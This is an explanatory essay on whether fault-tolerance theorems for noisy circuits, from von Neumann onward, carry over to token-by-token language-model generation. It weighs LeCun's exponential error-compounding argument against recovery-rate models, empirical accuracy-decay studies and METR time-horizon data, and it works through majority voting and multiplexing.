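# Do fault-tolerance theorems apply to autoregressive generation?

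## What is being asked, and what do the two sides of the comparison look like?

A fault-tolerance theorem states that a computation built from unreliable parts can run arbitrarily long and still give the correct result, provided that the parts fail rarely enough and their failures are not too strongly correlated. Von Neumann proved the first result of this kind, for networks of simple switching elements, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). He treated error as an essential part of computing, as important to the design of a machine as its logic.

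A large language model is a program that continues a text one token, or small piece, at a time. Each new token depends on all the text so far, including any mistakes the model has already made. Some people now want these models to complete tasks with thousands or even millions of dependent steps. According to one popular argument, accuracy on such tasks must decay exponentially with length. This raises the question of whether von Neumann's kind of guarantee carries over. Is there a fault rate below which extra copies, steps or checks would let a language model work reliably at any length? The faults in question here are wrong tokens, whereas *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) and *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) deal with faulty chips.

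### Noisy circuits

A Boolean circuit takes 0s and 1s as inputs and passes them through gates, each of which computes a simple function of its few inputs. A three-input majority gate, for instance, outputs whichever value at least two of its inputs have. Wires connect the output of one gate to the inputs of others. The wiring has no loops, so a gate's output never returns to that gate. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, give the usual definition of a noisy gate. Such a gate outputs the wrong value with some small probability ε, whatever its inputs, and its errors are independent of those at other gates.

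In *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, Sun (2025) splits a noisy gate's operation into two stages. The gate first computes the correct function of the inputs it actually receives, and then noise sometimes flips the result. The inputs affect the noise only through the computed value. Much of the comparison with language models depends on this split.

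Without protection, errors in a large circuit of this sort accumulate along the chain of gates until the final output has almost nothing to do with the input, a condition von Neumann called irrelevance. Shannon (1958) explained in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* that running the whole calculation many times and taking a majority vote isn't enough, because unreliable components also have to take the vote, so that vote needs another vote to check it, and so on. Von Neumann instead put correcting layers between the computing layers throughout the circuit.

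The resulting guarantee is roughly that, when ε is below a threshold, any function has a noisy circuit that computes it with an error probability under a fixed bound, which doesn't grow with the size of the computation. The threshold is 0.0073 in von Neumann's first construction with three-input majority gates. The circuit needs redundancy, meaning extra gates that only protect the computation, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes this as a modest overhead in the number of gates.

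"Reliable" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech. Evans and Schulman require only that the output be more likely right than wrong by a fixed margin on every input. If the answer comes out on a single wire, its error probability can't be below ε, because the last gate may fail and no later gate can correct it. nLab's *error threshold theorem* (2025), an entry in an online mathematics and physics wiki, describes the guarantee as arbitrarily error-free computation. Von Neumann reached arbitrarily small error probabilities, but only by carrying each bit on a large bundle of wires and reading the answer off the whole bundle.

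The theorem also guarantees only that a different, redundant circuit exists which does the same job reliably, not that the original circuit becomes reliable. So the claim that such a theorem applies to a language model could mean either that ordinary generation already contains enough protection against errors, or that an engineer could use the model as an unreliable part in a larger system that does. The second claim is much weaker and so easier to believe.

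### Autoregressive generation

Autoregressive generation means producing a text one token at a time, each drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens produced so far. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, breaks the process into a handful of operations:

1. A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary.
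2. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far.
3. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually by a random draw (sampling).
4. The software appends that token to the text.
5. The model runs again on the longer text, from operation 2 onward, until it produces an end marker or hits a length limit.

The context is the prompt and earlier output that the model reads when it produces the next token. It has a maximum size, so in a long enough run the oldest text may fall outside it. Huang and colleagues describe the standard way to avoid repeating work, a cache that keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens so that each new pass only has to process the latest one. But the weights and the tokens together determine the cache's contents, so the text is still the only thing that carries the computation forward.

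Temperature is a number T by which the software divides every score before it turns the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, "8" with a score of 5 and "9" with a score of 2. At T = 1 the model writes "9" about 4.7% of the time. At T = 2 this rises to about 18%, and at T = 0.5 it falls to about 0.25%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention the software takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding, and it involves no randomness.

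A model often does better on a problem with several steps if it writes out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This helps partly because the model does a limited amount of internal computation for each token, and the text serves as working memory where it can store a partial result and use it later. Boman cautions that the written reasoning may be incorrect and that later computation may ignore it, so a total the model writes down may not be the one it uses later.

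### Fault and error

Suppose a model has to keep a running total of 3, 5 and 2. The correct totals are 3, 8 and 10. The model writes 3, then writes 9 instead of 8, then adds 2 to the 9 and writes 11.

| Number to add | Total the model reads | Total the rule gives | Total the model writes | Right total | New fault? | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | no | no |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | yes | yes |
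| 2 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 10 | no | yes |

A fault is a step that departs from what the prescribed rule gives for the input the step actually received. An error is a wrong value in the state or text, whether it came from a fault at this step or from an earlier one. The 9 is both. The 11 is an error without a new fault, since 9 plus 2 really is 11. (Had the model slipped again and written 10, this would have been a second fault, and the total would have come out right by luck.)

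What counts as a fault depends on the prescribed rule. The table assumes the rule "add the next number to the last total". Under the rule "write the sum of all the numbers so far", the 11 would count as a new fault, because the 3, 5 and 2 were still in the context and the model could have added them again. A circuit designer specifies the function of every gate in advance, but nobody does this for a language model. Anyone counting faults in generated text therefore has to choose a rule first, and different rules can give different fault rates for the same text.

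"Fault" here has the meaning used in *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021), which studies a machine with a single head that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. A fault occurs whenever the machine does something other than what its transition table prescribes for its current configuration. Engineers often use the word differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error, and a fault in this sense may lie dormant for a long time before it does any harm. On that definition, the fault would be whatever in the weights makes the model get 3 plus 5 wrong, and the wrong final answer the user receives would be a failure.

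Language models read their own earlier errors, but that alone does not put them outside the theorems, because gates in a circuit also receive wrong outputs from earlier gates. Von Neumann's analysis starts from this fact. If the three wires into a majority gate carry wrong values with probabilities of at most η₁, η₂ and η₃, then the output is wrong with probability at most ε + η₁ + η₂ + η₃. The ε accounts for a new fault in the gate, and the other three terms account for errors inherited from its inputs.

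By definition, a noisy gate has the same error probability ε for every combination of inputs, so wrong inputs don't make it less reliable. In the running total, this would mean that the model adds 2 to a mistaken 9 as reliably as it adds 2 to a correct 8. Whether language models behave this way is an empirical question, and the procedure for generating text doesn't guarantee it.

### Which part corresponds to which

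Applying a theorem about circuits or Turing machines to a language model requires matching their parts to parts of the model. The following pairing seems the most natural.

| Part | In the theorems | In a language model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | A fixed function of a few inputs, wrong with probability ε | One pass of the model and the choice of a token | The pass reads the whole context, and often no single token is "the right one" |
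| Wire | Carries one gate's output to particular later gates | A written token, which later passes can read | There is no fixed wiring; which earlier tokens matter varies with the text |
| Memory | The tape of a Turing machine | The text so far | The model can add to the text but can't overwrite it |
| Program | The circuit layout or transition table, which faults can't alter | The weights, which stay fixed during generation | The weights may not implement the rule that the task calls for |
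| Clean input | Correct input bits, in coded form for the Turing machine | The prompt | The prompt has no protective code, and sits in the same context as the model's errors |

Memory is a fairly good match. In the harshest models, as Gács (1986) puts it, information stored anywhere during a computation is subject to decay and needs active maintenance. Çapuni and Gács had to drop this assumption for their machine, because a single head that can repair only a few cells at a time would never keep up if a constant fraction of the tape went bad at every step. In their model, faults affect only the head's operation, and the tape holds whatever the head last wrote. Generated tokens also stay as written, so the 9 remains in the context even if the model later writes "correction: the total is 8".

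The comparison is less clear for the input. Çapuni and Gács show that their machine can tolerate faults only if its input is written in a redundant code, with blocks whose size grows as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. A prompt is ordinary text without such a code, but the model can't damage it and can reread it as long as it fits in the context. The lack of a code may therefore matter less than it would on a tape that a misplaced head can overwrite.

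The comparison looks weakest for the program. Çapuni and Gács hard-wire the repair procedure into the transition table so that faults can't corrupt it, and frozen weights are equally safe from corruption. But the theorems also assume that the machine would follow the right rule if there were no noise, and training doesn't give a language model that property. Without randomness, the model still computes whatever function its weights define, which may well give 9 as the answer to 3 plus 5 in some contexts.

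A "gate" can also be defined at different sizes. A single token is the most literal option, but it makes faults hard to define because "8", "eight" and "The total is now 8" can all be acceptable continuations, even though they start with different tokens. (It matters less that tokens aren't bits, since *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* deals with noisy computation over larger alphabets.) A reasoning step, such as one update of the running total, is easier to mark right or wrong. A still larger option is one turn of an agent, a language model that acts in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works at about this scale, modeling a task as a chain of dependent calls, each of which returns the correct block of output with probability 1 − ε given a correct input.

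The condition "given a correct input" makes this ε different from a noisy gate's ε, which also covers wrong inputs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* assumes that a chain that has gone wrong stays wrong. Coarser steps are fewer, but each has more opportunities to go wrong. The choice of step size also determines where errors can be corrected. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) calls the granularity of error correction critical for tasks with thousands or millions of dependent steps.

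At temperature 0, "error probability" changes its meaning. Huang and colleagues switch off random sampling in their experiments so that the same prompt always gives the same output, though Boman notes that details of the hardware and arithmetic can still introduce some variation in practice. Without sampling noise, a model that writes 9 for this prompt will write 9 every time, so any remaining probability refers to variation over tasks and prompts. A fault rate of 1% then means that the model fails on one problem in a hundred, and fails on that problem every time. A noisy gate with ε = 0.01, by contrast, is wrong one time in a hundred on every input, which is why a second copy of the gate helps.

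## Does a small error rate per token doom long outputs?

The best-known argument that it does comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who also worked at Meta at the time. He set it out in a Twitter thread in 2023, and a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, keeps a copy. Let e be the probability that any generated token "exits the tree" of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

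$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate per token of e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and an answer of 1,000 tokens with probability of about 0.004%. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) gives the length over which the probability halves as roughly (ln 2)/e, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. Better training therefore allows longer texts, but the probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. LeCun's lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), call autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

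### The premises

Nobody disputes the algebra, but Miranda lists three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun acknowledged the second in his slides for a later seminar, which include the words "assuming independence of errors" (quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (reported in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

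Independence actually matters less than this suggests. Write $e_t$ for the probability of an error at step t, given that the text has had none so far. Then

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ tokens}) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

and this holds however the errors depend on each other. If every $e_t$ equals e, LeCun's formula follows, and it makes no difference what the model does after its first error. What the formula needs is an $e_t$ that doesn't shrink as the text grows. If it shrank as 0.01/t², for instance, the product would level off at about 98% and stay there at any length.

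Dependence does matter if e is an average, such as the share of wrong tokens in a large sample of texts. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong and every text has 100 tokens. If one text in a hundred is wrong throughout and the others are perfect, 99% of texts are error-free. If each text has exactly one wrong token, none are error-free. If errors are independent, about 37% are. The average error rate alone is therefore almost no help in estimating how many long texts are error-free.

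The meaning of (1−e)ⁿ also depends on what counts as correct. Suppose that in the running total from the previous section, a model writes 9 and then writes "correction: the total is 8". The text contains an error but ends with the right answer. If the tree of correct answers contains only flawless texts, writing 9 leaves the tree, and (1−e)ⁿ is the probability of a flawless text, which few users need. If the tree contains every text that can still end in the right answer, the model leaves it only by taking a step it can't undo, such as ending the answer while the total is still wrong or, for an agent, deleting a file it needed. The formula can still hold on this reading, but e is then the rate of these irreversible steps. That rate may be far below the rate of ordinary mistakes, and there's no particular reason for it to be constant.

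### Adding a recovery rate

The third premise is the easiest to replace with a number. Suppose the computation is in either a right or a wrong state at each step. It goes from right to wrong with probability e, and from wrong to right with probability r, the recovery rate. Miranda proposes a two-state chain of this kind as an alternative to LeCun's formula.

Let $w_t$ be the probability that the state is wrong after t steps. A state is wrong at the next step if it was wrong and didn't recover, or was right and went wrong:

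$$w_{t+1} = (1-r)\,w_t + e\,(1-w_t) = e + (1-e-r)\,w_t.$$

Setting $w_{t+1} = w_t = w^*$ gives the level at which the chain settles:

$$w^* = \frac{e}{e+r}.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap to this level shrinks by a factor of 1−e−r at every step, so a chain that starts in a right state has

$$w_t = \frac{e}{e+r}\left(1-(1-e-r)^t\right).$$

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the wrong fraction settles at 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. It reaches 4.3% within ten steps and then hardly changes, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. The average durations give the same result, since the state stays right for 1/e = 100 steps on average and wrong for 1/r = 5, which makes it wrong 5/105 of the time. With r = 0, the last equation reduces to LeCun's, and the state is right with probability (1−e)ᵗ.

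| Recovery rate r, with e = 0.01 | Right state after 100 steps | Right state in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 95% |

In every row, the probability of completing all 100 steps without an error is still 37%. LeCun's number and the 95% measure different properties of the same process.

The table also shows that having some recovery isn't enough. Suppose a bit passes through a long line of noisy gates that are meant to copy it, but each flips it with probability ε. A second flip restores the right value by luck, so e and r both equal ε and the bit ends up wrong half the time, which is von Neumann's irrelevance. To be useful, r has to be much larger than e, so recovery has to come from something that steers the state back towards the right value.

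The chain also makes strong assumptions. It treats all wrong states alike, so a computation that went wrong a thousand steps ago has the same chance of recovering as one that went wrong just now. A model that has built ten paragraphs on a mistaken total is probably less likely to recover than one that has just written the total. Whether earlier mistakes raise e or lower r has to be measured, and later sections take up that question.

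A theorem from July 2026 shows how much depends on the third premise. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, measures the distance between the generated text and a reference answer, and counts an output as acceptable while this distance stays within a tolerance. He assumes that adding tokens never brings two texts closer together, and that each new error adds to the distance that earlier errors have already created, which he calls drift. If at every step the next token has a probability of at least e of breaking the tolerance by itself, then a text of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most

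$$e^{-eL}$$

If each token independently has a small probability ε of being wrong, the probability that an output of L tokens contains no errors is about e^(−εL). For ε = 0.01 and L = 100, this is about 37%, and accumulated drift can only lower it.

Majumdar doesn't need independence for this, so his result is stronger than LeCun's formula. But his first assumption rules out recovery. Under it, no added token can reduce the distance, so the words "correction: the total is 8" can't undo any of the distance that the 9 created. He then considers a checker that, unlike von Neumann's voting gates, is perfect. It inspects the text at intervals and replaces a text that has drifted with one that hasn't, so that drift starts again from zero. He expects such checks to work well for code, where syntax and types expose many mistakes close to where they occur, and badly for poetry, where quality depends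 on the whole.

In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that "inner monologue", or written-out reasoning, settled whether language models can recover from errors. A model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it, and finish with the right answer, so the probability of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer. This refutes the claim that errors only ever accumulate, but it doesn't show that r is large or stays large over long texts.

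Another commenter in the same discussion defended LeCun's conclusion with a different argument. If a language model's distribution differs from that of human text by even a small average amount per token, the difference compounds, and a long text from the model becomes exponentially less probable under the human distribution than a typical human text of the same length. As the model writes, it also moves further from its training data and has seen fewer examples of how to recover from mistakes. The reply was that a long text can be extremely improbable as an exact sequence and still make perfect sense, which seems right to the extent that sense is what people want from it. The commenter also conceded that some abilities may never break down, such as grammar, because the internet is full of small mistakes followed by correct text, whereas scientific papers rarely show their authors' mistakes.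 If so, r varies by type of mistake within a single model, and it should be highest for the types that people correct in public.

### Accuracy on longer and longer tasks

Several researchers have tried to replace (1−e)ⁿ with a formula closer to what models do. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, keep the idea that an error is final but drop the single error rate. They assume that only k of the n tokens are "key" tokens, whose correctness depends on distant context or on outside knowledge, and that the others are much safer:

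$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

How fast accuracy falls then depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with the text's length n. If k grows as the logarithm of n, accuracy falls only as a power of n. If k grows as the square root of n, accuracy falls faster than that but still slower than exponentially. If k stops growing, accuracy levels off. All three results also require the error rate of ordinary tokens to fall towards zero fast enough as n grows. For example, if that rate stays at 0.01% and there are ten key tokens with a 5% error rate, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 54% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens is correct only 22% of the time.

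There is little evidence that k grows slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues draw it from others' work on attention, embeddings and voting, and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also describe the share of key tokens, k/n, as small and stable. If the share is stable, k grows in proportion to n, so the decay is exponential again, but slower. The model therefore shows a way for long texts to avoid exponential decay, but there is little reason so far to think that they do.

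Raju and Netrapalli (2026) have much more data in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They studied repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as adding long numbers, reversing a list, or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention, the part of the model that sets how much weight each earlier token gets, add up over the context and push the model's internal result away from the correct one. The model still picks the right token as long as this deviation stays below a threshold, but picks a wrong one above it.

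To turn this into a formula, they treat the largest deviation during a task as a random vector with q independent components, each drawn from a bell curve. The number q counts the directions in which a plausible wrong token lies. If the spread of each component grows in proportion to the task's length c, the accuracy is

$$a = P\!\left(\chi^2_q < \frac{q}{s\,c^2}\right),$$

where $\chi^2_q$ is the sum of the squares of q standard bell-curve variables and s is a small noise parameter (their own symbol for it is r). For q = 2 this simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(sc^2)}$. With s = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. It stays near 100% for a while, drops, and then has a long tail in which each doubling of length cuts accuracy to about a quarter.

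Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1), using 200,000 prompts. They report that it fits well in most cases, deviates systematically in some and fails completely in one, and that a formula of the (1−e)ⁿ type fits badly. The spread grows in proportion to c only if the inaccuracies in attention are correlated. If they were uncorrelated, it would grow as the square root of c, and Raju and Netrapalli say that this version fits about as well, so the fit is weaker evidence of correlation than it may seem. They prefer the correlated version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

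In this error model, the randomness comes from the input, much as at temperature 0, because the deviation depends on which numbers the language model has to add. If that's right, running the language model again on the same sum will tend to produce the same deviation, so a second copy won't help much.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Focused Are LLMs?*, ran similar experiments on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, with code execution and web access turned off. In one task the model had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, so that no position depended on any other. Accuracy stayed close to perfect for short strings and then fell off a cliff, typically at a length between 10 and 100. They fitted

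$$P(\text{correct}) = \exp\!\left(-\beta_0\,\alpha^{\,n-1}\,n\right),$$

where β₀ is a basic error rate and α a factor by which the effective rate grows with every extra token. At α = 1 this is plain exponential decay. At β₀ = 0.001 and α = 1.05, the model gets 95% of 20-token outputs right, 58% of 50-token outputs, and practically no 100-token outputs. Yet five separate 20-token pieces would all be right 78% of the time, if splitting and joining them introduced no errors. Hou and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks for this reason.

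They conclude from the cliff that earlier tokens affect the error rate of later ones. This could well be true, but the curve alone doesn't show it, because a longer task also has a longer input. If longer inputs make every token harder, the curve bends in the same way even when no mistake affects the next. Raju and Netrapalli give roughly this second explanation. The two formulas also differ for very long tasks, where one has a long tail and the other almost none. But accuracy there is close to zero, and with about 200 samples per length it's hard to tell 1% from 0%.

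Both groups find that simple exponential decay doesn't fit accuracy on repetitive tasks. Models do better on short tasks than a constant error rate would predict, and beyond the cliff their accuracy falls faster than exponentially, at least for a while. Neither result supports the idea that accuracy levels off. But exact-match scoring on tasks like these would rarely reveal a correction, because a wrong letter in the final output counts as a failure whatever comes after it.

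### Half-lives and time horizons

Results differ on longer, more realistic tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

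Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of these curves. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Its success rate then halves with every further stretch of length h, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

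This is LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The formula also implies that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, and took the fit as a hint that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

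Most of the other figures are lower. Kwa and colleagues found that the ratio of 80% to 50% horizons was about 0.2. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope for the fitted curves that implies the same ratio. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09.

For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, the figures are 3 hours 6 minutes and at least 16 hours, so the ratio is at most 0.19. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It listed no later model by mid-August 2026. The Mythos figures also come from the larger task set introduced in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so they aren't directly comparable with the older figures for Opus 4.5.

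A low ratio means that the success rate falls early and then holds up better than it would under a constant hazard. Ord dropped his original hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of the METR data with the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve. This curve has an extra parameter k, which is unrelated to the number of key tokens. At k = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Under this curve the ratio of horizons is 0.32 to the power 1/k, or about 0.15 for a typical model and 0.05 for people. Ord had expected a more human value of k for Opus 4.5 because of its two horizons, but the estimate was close to those of other models, a mismatch he suspects is due to noise.

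It would be tempting to read a falling hazard as recovery at work, with an agent that gets safer the longer it survives. But a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern with no recovery at all, as Ord had already noted in his first paper. Suppose that 60% of tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 20 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Each task has a perfectly constant hazard. Over the whole set, the success rate is

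$$S(t) = 0.6\cdot 2^{-t/20} + 0.4\cdot 2^{-t/0.5},$$

with t in hours. This passes through 80% at about 28 minutes and through 50% at about 5 hours 16 minutes. The ratio is 0.09, and both horizons are close to those of Opus 4.5. The hard tasks pull success down early, and after a few hours almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, so the average hazard falls although no single hazard does.

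The METR data contain direct evidence of such a mix. METR runs each task six times. An agent running GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a single half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes governed all of these tasks, the agent would succeed all six times on fewer than 7% of them.

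A more basic limit is that each run contributes only a pass or a fail, and the curve compares different tasks of different lengths. It doesn't record when in a run the agent made an error or whether it recovered from earlier ones. The time axis measures how long people take, and METR notes that agents often need fewer actions than people do. So a ratio of 0.32 wouldn't prove that errors within a run are independent and final, and a ratio of 0.09 doesn't rule that out. METR attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, which fits a rising r, but the ratio can't confirm it.

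### Which premise a fault-tolerance theorem removes

The noisy gates in von Neumann's circuits satisfy LeCun's first two premises exactly. With ε = 0.001 and a million gates, the chance that no gate fails is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴. But a properly built circuit is still reliable, because its correcting layers remove errors about as fast as the gates introduce them. This correction corresponds to r in the two-state chain.

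LeCun's argument shows that if errors are final and the chance of a new one never falls below some fixed level, sufficiently long outputs will almost certainly fail, and no training short of perfection will prevent it. A fault-tolerance theorem would allow errors to be corrected, even though the chance of a new one would stay above that level. LeCun's critics most often attack his assumption that errors are independent, but independence would help fault tolerance, because redundancy works best when copies fail separately.

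## How do unreliable gates compute reliably?

Von Neumann had to obtain recovery from gates that fail as often as the gates they protect. His treatment of error begins with a stored bit that has no protection at all. It behaves like the bit in the previous section that passes through a long line of noisy gates, which is the two-state chain with e and r both equal to ε. If the bit starts out right, the probability that it is still right after s gates is

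$$\rho_s = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^s.$$

For ε = 0.01 and 100 gates, 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so the bit is right with probability 57%. After 500 gates, that probability is very close to 50%.

### Three copies and a vote

Now suppose that three wires carry copies of the same bit, and that each is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. A perfect majority gate gives the wrong value if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3x²(1−x), or if all three are, which has probability x³. The sum is 3x² − 2x³. A noisy gate then flips the result of the vote with probability ε. Its output is wrong if the vote was wrong and the gate didn't flip it, or if the vote was right and the gate did:

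$$x' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3x^2-2x^3).$$

For small x, this is roughly ε + 3x². The bound from the first section gives ε + 3x here because it allows for three different inputs, any one of which can make the output wrong. When the inputs are three copies of one value, at least two must be wrong to cause an error, so x is squared.

The outputs of such votes can feed another layer of votes, as long as each gate's three inputs come from separate copies of the preceding circuit. With ε = 0.01 and an initial error probability of 0.1, the error probability falls to 0.037, 0.014 and 0.011 over the next three layers, then settles near 0.0103 and stays there however many layers follow. Each layer removes nearly all of the earlier error and adds about 0.01 of new error. A two-state chain would need a recovery rate of about 0.96 to reach the same error probability.

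The threshold is easier to see if we track the margin m = 1 − 2x, the probability that a wire is right minus the probability that it is wrong. The equation above then becomes

$$m' = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{3m-m^3}{2}.$$

When m is small, m³ is negligible. The vote multiplies the margin by 1.5, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1−2ε. The margin therefore grows only if 1.5(1−2ε) is greater than 1, which means ε < 1/6. Above this value every vote leaves a smaller margin than it received, and the bit fades just as it does without protection, only more slowly. Below it, setting m′ = m gives the level at which the margin settles:

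$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-6\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}}.$$

| Gate noise ε | Error with repeated voting, in the long run | Error of an unprotected bit after 100 gates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 43% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 50% |
| 15% | 31% | 50% |
| 16.7% | 50% | 50% |

Mozeika, Saad and Raymond (2018), in *Computing with Noise*, derived the same threshold with methods from statistical physics, where it appears as a phase transition, like the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. Below the threshold of 1/6, the circuit has two stable states, one for each value of the bit, because the equation is symmetric. If more than half of the copies are wrong at the start, repeated voting makes nearly all of them wrong and keeps them that way, because a vote restores the majority value whether or not it is correct.

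### From storing to computing

So far the circuit only stores a bit. A gate that computes something combines different values, so its inputs' errors add up. Von Neumann therefore alternated the two kinds of layer. Suppose every computing gate's output is wrong with probability at most η. A vote over three copies brings this down to f(η), where f is the voting equation above, and the next computing gate raises it again to at most ε + 3f(η). The pattern can continue forever if

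$$\varepsilon + 3f(\eta) \le \eta.$$

With ε = 0.0041, for instance, η = 0.02 works. The vote lowers the error probability from 2% to about 0.5%, and the next computing gate raises it back to just under 2%. The largest ε for which any η works is 0.0073, the source of the figure in the first section. This limit is far below 1/6 because the argument assumes the worst case for computing gates and allows only one round of voting between them.

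The first construction has two drawbacks. Each layer needs three copies of everything before it, so the number of gates grows as 3ⁿ for n consecutive steps. For 160 steps, that is about 2 × 10⁷⁶ gates, which von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. The answer also still comes from a single final gate, which limits the probability of a correct result to about 1−ε.

### Bundles of wires

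Von Neumann's second construction, which he called multiplexing, avoids both problems. It carries each bit on a bundle of N wires. If at least 93% of the wires carry a 1, the bundle counts as a 1, and if at most 7% do, it counts as a 0. Anything in between is a malfunction. To compute one step on such bundles, the circuit does the following:

1. N gates work in parallel. The first takes the first wire of each input bundle, the second takes the second wire of each, and so on.
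2. Each output wire splits into copies, and a fixed but irregular rewiring scatters these copies across the bundle.
3. A layer of noisy gates combines the scattered wires in small groups and produces a new bundle of N wires.

The third operation is the restoring step. The first operation needs it because the wrong wires in two input bundles can add up, so two bundles with 7% wrong wires each may give one with 14%. With perfect majority gates, a restoring step turns a bundle with 21% wrong wires into one with under 12%, and a second step turns that into one with about 4%. The rewiring matters as much as the votes, because copies split from the same wire are either all right or all wrong, and a vote among them would change nothing.

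Von Neumann worked out the numbers for NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1, and from which one can build any Boolean function. A layer of NAND gates also inverts the bundle, so he used two restoring layers in a row, for a total of 3N gates in place of each original one. The scheme works for ε below 0.0107. At ε = 0.005, the probability that one such step malfunctions depends on the size of the bundle as follows. (A later editor of the lectures recalculated these values, because one of the printed formulas contains an error.)

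| Wires per bundle | Probability of malfunction per step |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

As an example, von Neumann took a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating 200,000 times a second, and asked for an average of one error every eight hours. That is one error in 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, and bundles of about 14,000 wires are enough to achieve it. Adding 25% more wires would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable. Because the malfunction probability falls exponentially with the bundle size N, doubling the length of the computation takes only about 360 more wires per bundle. In general, N has to grow as the logarithm of the number of steps. Redundancy of 14,000 was impractical with vacuum tubes, as he acknowledged, but it is far less than 3¹⁶⁰.

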